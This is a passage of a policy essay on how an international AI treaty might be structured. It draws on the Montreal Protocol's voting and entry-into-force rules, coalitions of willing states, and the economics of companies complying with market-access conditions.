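The ozone treaty's members have hardly tested this rule. The OECD reported in 1997 that they decided by consensus in practice. In July 2026 an official warned that a vote on a committee seat would be the first failure of consensus in the protocol's history, according to a meeting record from the Ozone Secretariat. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, since they could be outvoted, or members may simply have agreed.

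An AI treaty could use the same method to keep its tests up to date with the technology. Governments would ratify the basic duties once, then revise the technical requirements by vote as models improved, instead of negotiating a new treaty each time.

The United States and China might refuse to join a treaty that let other countries tighten the rules for American and Chinese developers. One option is the voting rule in the original 1987 ozone treaty, which required a two-thirds majority that also represented at least half of the members' consumption of the regulated chemicals. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for computing power, but the United States has so much of it that this would probably restore its veto. Giving each country an equal vote would avoid that, but the countries with the most developers might leave or never join. Majority voting also makes undecided governments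 targets for threats, as it did in the shipping talks.

### A treaty among willing states

Governments that want strict rules could also start with a treaty among themselves, as the opponents of cluster munitions did. Without the United States and China, the treaty would be weaker because few advanced AI developers would be based in member countries. But the members could apply its rules to every company that sells AI in their countries, as the EU does with its AI Act.

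Whether a company would comply depends on what it would lose by leaving the members' markets. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in profit from the treaty's members and would have to spend $200 million on testing. It would be $1.8 billion better off complying than leaving. If only one small country imposed the same requirement, and the developer earned $50 million in profit there, it would do better to leave. Members therefore gain bargaining power by acting together, although their citizens may get new models later and some investment may go elsewhere.

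Restricting market access would give members little leverage over models that companies don't sell, and none over a foreign army's systems. A company could keep its most dangerous model for internal research and sell only a weaker one that passes the tests. This gap is serious if the greatest danger comes from AI that helps build its successors, as Amodei fears, because much of that work happens before a company sells anything.

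An AI treaty could protect early members from bearing the costs alone by taking effect only once its members had a set share of the world's computing power. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition, requiring at least 11 ratifications by parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. A high threshold would reassure governments that their competitors were bound too, but it would let the United States keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying. A low threshold would let willing states begin. They could set rules for products sold in their markets but would have little control over how American and Chinese companies develop them.
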